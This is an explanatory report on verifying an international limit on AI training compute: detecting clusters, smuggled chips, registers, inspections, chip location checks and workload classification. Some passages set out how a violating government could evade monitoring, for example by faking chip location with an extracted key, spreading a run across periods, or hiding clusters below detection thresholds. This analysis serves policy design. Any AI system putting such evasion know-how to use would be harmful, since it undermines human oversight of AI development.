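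Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws a steady 10 megawatts or so, but so do some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100s draw. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

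Scher and colleagues similarly think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, that those with 10,000 probably are too, that 1,000 is uncertain, and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about governments that try to hide a site. They say that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

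The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has more than 600 times as many chips as a 16-chip limit would allow. To find clusters between those sizes, governments would have to depend on records and people.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling despite American export controls shows how easily officials can lose track of chips. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but they give no source for this tenfold range. A million chips would be about 5% of the world's total and nearly as many as the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming an owner.

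Smuggled chips are most dangerous if someone brings them together in one large cluster. They pose much less risk if hundreds of companies own them and use them for ordinary business, but a government could later seize them for a secret project, and the chips would not appear in any official sales record.

Trade statistics can help investigators find smuggling routes. Ansari describes research that uses customs data to identify countries through which restricted chips pass on their way to forbidden buyers. Investigators still have to find out where the chips ended up.

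### Registers and inspections

Scher and colleagues propose that each country give the agreement's technical body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

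Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Without this rule, owners could report working chips as broken and keep them. If 3% of the world's chips failed each year, owners would write off about 600,000 annually.

Most of these rules have precedents in arms control. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships and the tonnage of each. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site plans for their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under supervision.

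Nuclear monitoring is probably the closest model for inspecting data centers. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could similarly count a data center's chips once and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, provided governments let the inspectors in.

Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left the site in the meantime. At that rate, checking 200 suspicious buildings in one country would take ten years, so inspectors could use these visits only to follow up on good tips.

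Such an inspection would also need the Executive Council's consent, which is a serious flaw because the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the proposal, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it.

MIRI's draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence. They would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, as several Cold War treaties required. A country that blocked an inspection would raise suspicion, but the other would still have to decide how to respond without seeing inside the building.

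### How chips differ from missiles and uranium

There are far more AI chips than missiles, and private companies own most of the chips. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are small, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Inspectors could recognise today's AI chips on closer examination by their large memory and specialised circuits.

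Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and the IAEA can sample the environment for traces of undeclared nuclear work, but chips leave no such traces. Inspectors would also learn less from a correct count of chips than from a correct count of nuclear material, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

People can copy an illegal model and send the copies elsewhere, which they cannot do with a missile. Inspectors who arrive after a training run may therefore be able to seize the chips but not recover every copy.

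Chips are easier to control in one respect, since they typically last only a few years. A country with a hidden stockpile would eventually have to replace it, and by then inspectors might be watching every chip factory.

### Chips that report where they are

Remote location checks could reduce the need for inspectors to visit. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge being sent must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows.

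Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. He considers software-based checks feasible in the near term, because the H100 already has security features that could support them. Versions that could withstand serious tampering still need research.

The main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Owners could also refuse to install the necessary software, so remote checks could not by themselves find chips that a government was hiding. The checks would be more useful for detecting that a legally exported chip had moved or stopped replying.

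The US Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Because it applies to exports, it would not help inspectors track chips inside the United States or those already abroad.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Owners will not want to reveal model weights, customers' conversations or military data. Inspectors therefore need evidence that shows what kind of work a chip is doing without exposing this information.

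Measurements of electricity use, network traffic, and processor and memory use could help show whether a cluster is training AI. Heavy traffic between groups of chips, for example, suggests training. Ansari reports that programs trained on such measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

That result comes from settings where users weren't trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested how well it holds when users cheat. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden. A program that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 innocent ones. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof of a violation.

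Slow connections between groups of chips, as in a fixed set, would make the task easier by hindering large-scale training in the first place.

Another method is to account for every hour of chip time, using logs similar to those in Larsen and Dean's pacing plan. Inspectors would verify enough of the entries to show that the remaining hours could not add up to a forbidden training run. On MIRI's assumptions, 10^24 operations take about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for all but 1.3% of them, or all but 0.13% at a site with 100,000 H100s. They would also need to total the unverified hours across periods, because a violator could spread a training run over several of them.

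To test the declarations, inspectors could re-run a random sample and compare the results. If a share s of the entries is false, the chance that n randomly chosen entries include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 1.3% of a log's entries are false, a random sample of 230 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. That sample is less than a quarter of a percent of a log with 100,000 equal entries. If only 0.13% are false, inspectors would need to sample about 2,300 entries for the same chance. Random checks could therefore take fairly little computing, as long as re-running a false entry exposes it.

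The practical difficulty is deciding where to do the re-running. The operator has to be confident that the inspectors' computers will not leak its data, and the inspectors that the operator has not tampered with those computers. Scher and Thiergart call for work on mutually trusted data centers to begin early, because they would be hard to build.

Cryptographic methods could replace some of this trust. A developer could save snapshots of the model during training, with a record of the data it used, so that a verifier could rerun parts of the training and check that the results match. Chips can also run code in a protected area that the owner cannot read or alter, and certify which code ran there. Ansari reports that on current AI chips, this protection does not cover jobs that use several chips. It is therefore unsuitable for checking a frontier training run, which uses thousands.

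If these methods failed, Scher and colleagues' plan would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. This makes the plan less dependent on unproven technology, but it could be very expensive for companies and their customers. The plan also gives foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence sites, where a government could most easily run a secret project.

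All these methods are better at detecting training than at showing what a finished model is doing. Inspectors might confirm that a site was only running an approved model without knowing that the model was designing better training methods.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates methods by how much development they still need, and the table arranges his ratings by task. "Needs engineering" means the method needs no fundamental research, and "needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

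| Task | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record new chips | Customs data, export controls | A registry of chips, factory controls | |
| Find existing chips | Inspections, rough power monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | |
| Confirm that chips have not moved | Inspections | Location checks in software | Tamper-resistant location checks |
| Check how owners use them | Cloud providers' records, workload classification with honest users | Classification that resists cheating | Metering on the chip, proof of training, protected computing at scale |

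The methods in the first column mostly depend on people entering buildings or on companies handing over records, so the obstacle is more political than technical. AI Frontiers is probably right that inspectors with full access could detect a large forbidden run at a declared site. Methods that would let governments verify an agreement with less access still need research.

A method's readiness is also a poor guide to how small a cluster it can find. Satellites work today but stop being useful for clusters smaller than about 10,000 chips. A chip registry would still help if the limit were much lower, because it records individual chips, but it would include only the chips that someone had registered.

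### How many chips could go missing

Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. For plutonium it is eight kilograms. A similar figure for chips depends on how large a training run governments want to prevent. The table assumes that a violator has a year, uses 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% utilisation. It treats each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips as one H100.

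| Training run to prevent | H100s needed for a year | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit | 80 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 x 10^26 FLOP, estimated for Grok 4 | 40,000 | 1 in 500 |

Even if governments accounted for 99.8% of all chips, the rest would be enough for a secret training run of Grok 4's size. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, they would have to account for all but 0.0004% of chips, which no inventory is likely to achieve. Governments could therefore enforce MIRI's lower training limit at declared sites, but not against every hidden group of chips.

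If Koopmanschap and Barten are right that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, those chips could complete 25 training runs of Grok 4's size in a year. They are very unlikely to be in one place, because together they would draw at least a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. But 40,000 chips, enough to complete one such run in a year, would need only about 40 megawatts. Satellites could probably find a site of that size if nobody was hiding it, but might miss it if a government was.

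Missing chips would matter less if the goal were only to stop developers from going well beyond today's models. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 400,000 H100s running for a year, or 2% of the world's total. A project that large would be difficult to supply and staff in secret.

The number of chips that governments can safely lose track of will fall as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, then about two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a developer will be able to match it with a tenth of the chips, or 4,000 H100s running for a year. A cluster of that size is well below what satellites can reliably detect.
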